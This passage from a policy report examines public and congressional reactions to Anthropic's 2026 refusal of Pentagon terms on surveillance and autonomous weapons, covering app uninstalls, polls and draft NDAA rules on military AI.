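The 295 percent figure compares one unusual day with the day before, so an average over several days is a better guide. From February 28 to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. That could still be a small share of users for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. Uninstalls rose another 8 percent on March 3, so the reaction had not yet faded, but four days are too few to show whether people stayed away. People who delete the app can also keep using the website or reinstall the app later.

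Claude's ranking should be read with similar caution. Download charts count new installations, which favors an app that most people don't yet have. Some people probably downloaded Claude out of curiosity because the president had just attacked Anthropic by name. Disapproval also does not reliably stop people from using AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened.

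OpenAI still took the reaction seriously. Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", and within three days it had announced the surveillance amendment.

While consumers rushed to Claude, many of Anthropic's business customers worried about being associated with the company. A contractor that keeps Claude may lose government work, a risk that people who use it at home don't face. A lab that sells mainly to companies would therefore find the events of that spring less encouraging than one that sells mainly to individuals.

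### Why Google drew less anger

Google signed two months later, on terms that Ó hÉigeartaigh judged weaker than OpenAI's, but the public reaction seems to have been milder. The most obvious explanation is timing. OpenAI looked opportunistic because it signed within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and inconsistent because Altman had already endorsed Anthropic's limits. By late April, when Google signed, a third agreement was hardly surprising.

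People also had less to react to in Google's case. OpenAI published part of its contract, which let lawyers criticize it clause by clause, while Google's wording came out through a single leak. Google's products are also much harder to give up. ChatGPT is a separate app with a close substitute, but Google's AI is built into its search engine, email and phone software.

The order of events doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but the first two would give labs bad incentives. If consumers mainly punish the first company to replace the one that refused, the others can avoid most of the penalty by waiting. If consumers punish the company that discloses its terms, labs will disclose less. Google signed after seeing the reaction to OpenAI, so the prospect of a boycott was evidently not enough to stop it.

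### What the polls asked

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 US adults on February 25, the day before Amodei's public refusal. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that, when asked to choose, a small majority favored letting AI companies restrict the use of their technology, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, over requiring them to give the military full access to ensure national security.

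Three more polls followed within about two weeks. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked whether a human operator should have to give approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target. Demand Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, asked about the government's power to compel companies. In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research asked voters which side they took.

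| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25 | 1,976 adults | May companies restrict use, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| ARI | March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | Must a human approve before an AI system kills? | 73% yes, 13% no |
| Demand Progress | March 6–8 | 1,251 likely voters | May the government compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
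| Change Research | March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | Nearly half for Anthropic |

The public agreed more about the two uses than about who should forbid them. In the Demand Progress poll, 53 percent opposed compelled access for military operations, while 66 percent opposed it for analyzing Americans' personal data, including a majority of Republicans (52 percent). In ARI's poll, 60 percent had little or no trust in the federal government not to abuse AI surveillance tools.

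Support for the companies depended heavily on the wording of the question. ITIF also asked more generally about companies limiting how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Among Republicans, 65 percent sided with the companies on that question, but only 43 percent did when the alternative was full military access for national security. Democrats' support fell less, from 73 to 58 percent. Questions about "unrestricted access" that don't mention security, like Demand Progress's, will probably overstate how many people would back a company in a real dispute.

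The party split also weakens public opinion as a defense for the next company that refuses a government demand. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44 percent told ITIF that penalizing Anthropic was necessary for national security, and 39 percent called it government overreach. Republican voters did not clearly oppose the penalties, and the officials who imposed them answer mainly to those voters. A later survey, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), found praise for Anthropic across party lines in May. But respondents were first told that the government had blacklisted the company for refusing mass surveillance, and then asked, "What do you think about AI being used in war?" Their answers are useful as examples of opinion but are a poor measure of how common each opinion is.

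People may have opposed autonomous killing and mass surveillance long before February, so these results do not show that Anthropic changed anyone's mind. A survey experiment could test whether it did by describing the dispute to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and then asking everyone the same questions. It could also vary whether the description says a rival had signed, which would show whether people hold companies to a higher standard after one of them refuses.

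### Military AI in the defense authorization bill

In March a bipartisan group of former defense and intelligence officials, including a vice president of ARI, asked Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. By June several Democrats, including Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, had proposed rules for military AI. Senator Mark Kelly wrote another bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

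These proposals had their best chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets Pentagon policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the act as one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year. Earlier versions largely banned the government from using Huawei's telecommunications equipment and, more recently, certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek.

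The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the AI sections largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The sections also include much of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill.

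The draft accepts autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The official title of the Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), similarly begins with a policy of "maximizing autonomy". But the draft would require that human operators can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selects targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses, and could never use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

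Kelly's amendment would write into law Directive 3000.09, the 2023 Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract cites. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and if it became law, the Pentagon could no longer change that requirement on its own. On June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to update the directive within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, explain that the amendment would effectively override that order by keeping humans involved in decisions to kill.

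The House took a different approach in its Armed Services subcommittee draft, which included a program for reporting AI incidents, a framework for deploying models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

Democrats, who wrote most of the Senate's AI provisions, have also held up the bill that contains them. Kelly voted against it in committee because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress. Senate Democrats then kept it from reaching the floor for similar reasons. Reed said lawmakers could revive it quickly if the "stars align", according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026).

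In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate version that had passed only in committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked Congress to include robust limits on military AI. The bill was still pending on November 17, when Tiahrt (2026) urged legislators in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* not to add provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. If the Senate passes its version, negotiators from the two chambers will have to agree on a single text, and they could change or remove the AI provisions.

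### How the Senate draft compares with Anthropic's limits

| | Anthropic's limits | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with current models | No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States |
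| Models covered | Claude | Any model the Pentagon uses |
| Who can change the rule | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by agreement | Congress |

The weapons provision is weaker than Anthropic's limit. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service as saying that the directive's wording does not require "manual human 'control'" of a weapon. A person could assess an area, send in a drone, and leave it to operate autonomously. Under that reading, that person has exercised judgment even though nobody approved the individual strike. Anthropic would probably call the drone a fully autonomous weapon, as would many of the 73 percent in ARI's poll who wanted human approval before a system can kill.

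The original Coons-Reed bill resembles Anthropic's reasoning more than Anthropic's wording. It would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is similar, except that Anthropic wanted a say in when its model was ready.

The draft's limits on surveillance look broader than those Anthropic asked for. The wording in the table, which comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. It would protect foreigners as well as Americans in the United States, but might not protect Americans abroad. Because the draft restricts what the Pentagon does with AI, it might also cover data bought from brokers.

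However, a ban on tracking any individual in the country would interfere with ordinary work such as guarding a military base, so its effect will depend heavily on its definitions and exceptions. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) likewise argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in how Congress would protect civilians.

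### Whether the dispute prompted the bills

*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) said the legislation followed "attempts by DOD to blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" that had required safeguards and prohibited mass surveillance. Because the bill's sponsors made this link themselves, it is unusually direct evidence that a company's refusal influenced a proposed law.

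The bill also had motives other than the dispute. Coons and Reed's (2026) summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, begins with the need to keep up with China and Russia. The war with Iran had also made military AI more urgent as an issue. The military used Claude on the first day of the war, and a missile strike on a school killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part, though one scholar blamed outdated information in the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it.

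Several of the provisions are also older than the dispute. In 2023, legislators from both parties sought the ban on AI nuclear launches, and the Pentagon issued its current directive on autonomous weapons. Congress had added new reporting duties about that directive to each of the previous three defense bills. It could plausibly have tightened the rules on weapons in 2026 even if Anthropic had signed.

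The surveillance ban is more likely to have resulted from the confrontation. It can't have come from Directive 3000.09, which is about weapons, and Coons specifically mentioned companies that prohibited mass surveillance in his announcement.

### Turning company limits into law

A statute would remove the penalty a company faces for holding a limit on its own. The Senate draft would restrict the customer, so the limit would apply whichever company supplied the model. In the five-firm example, the government could no longer get the disputed use by signing with firm E. Firms A to D could then accept an "any lawful use" term without giving up the limit, and the government would have no reason to penalize them. The new limit would also apply automatically to existing contracts, including xAI's.

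Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, thinks companies should have sought such laws years ago. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he accused them of stalling regulation and said, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argued that competition might have put less pressure on them if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments binding. This criticism applies to Anthropic too, although Amodei did point out the gap in surveillance law.

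Exceptions could remove much of the protection a law provides. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review of an autonomous weapon for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defense bill, the Pentagon has had to tell congressional committees about each waiver within 30 days, but it does not need their permission. If the new statute still allows these waivers, a weapon could be in use for weeks before any legislator hears of it.

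Enforcement is the other difficulty. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Basumallik and colleagues describe a similar weakness in existing AI provisions, which leave key terms undefined and depend on legislators to keep asking for briefings. Hegseth, who would be in charge, said in a January memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A supplier that controls its own filters could block a prohibited request, which a statute can't do by itself. Company limits would therefore still be useful after Congress acted, but a company might drop them, arguing that the law now covers the matter.

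The Senate provisions are in a defense bill and apply only to the Pentagon. An immigration agency could still use the same models to track people unless Congress passed a separate law.

Hegseth and critics such as Khlaaf agree that private executives should not have been setting these limits. Statutes have an advantage over contracts because voters can read them and remove the legislators who wrote them. But nine months after Anthropic's refusal, Congress had not passed the new rules, and the companies that signed had left the Pentagon to interpret the old ones. A future majority in Congress could instead require companies to give the military full access, which 29 percent of adults in ITIF's poll wanted.
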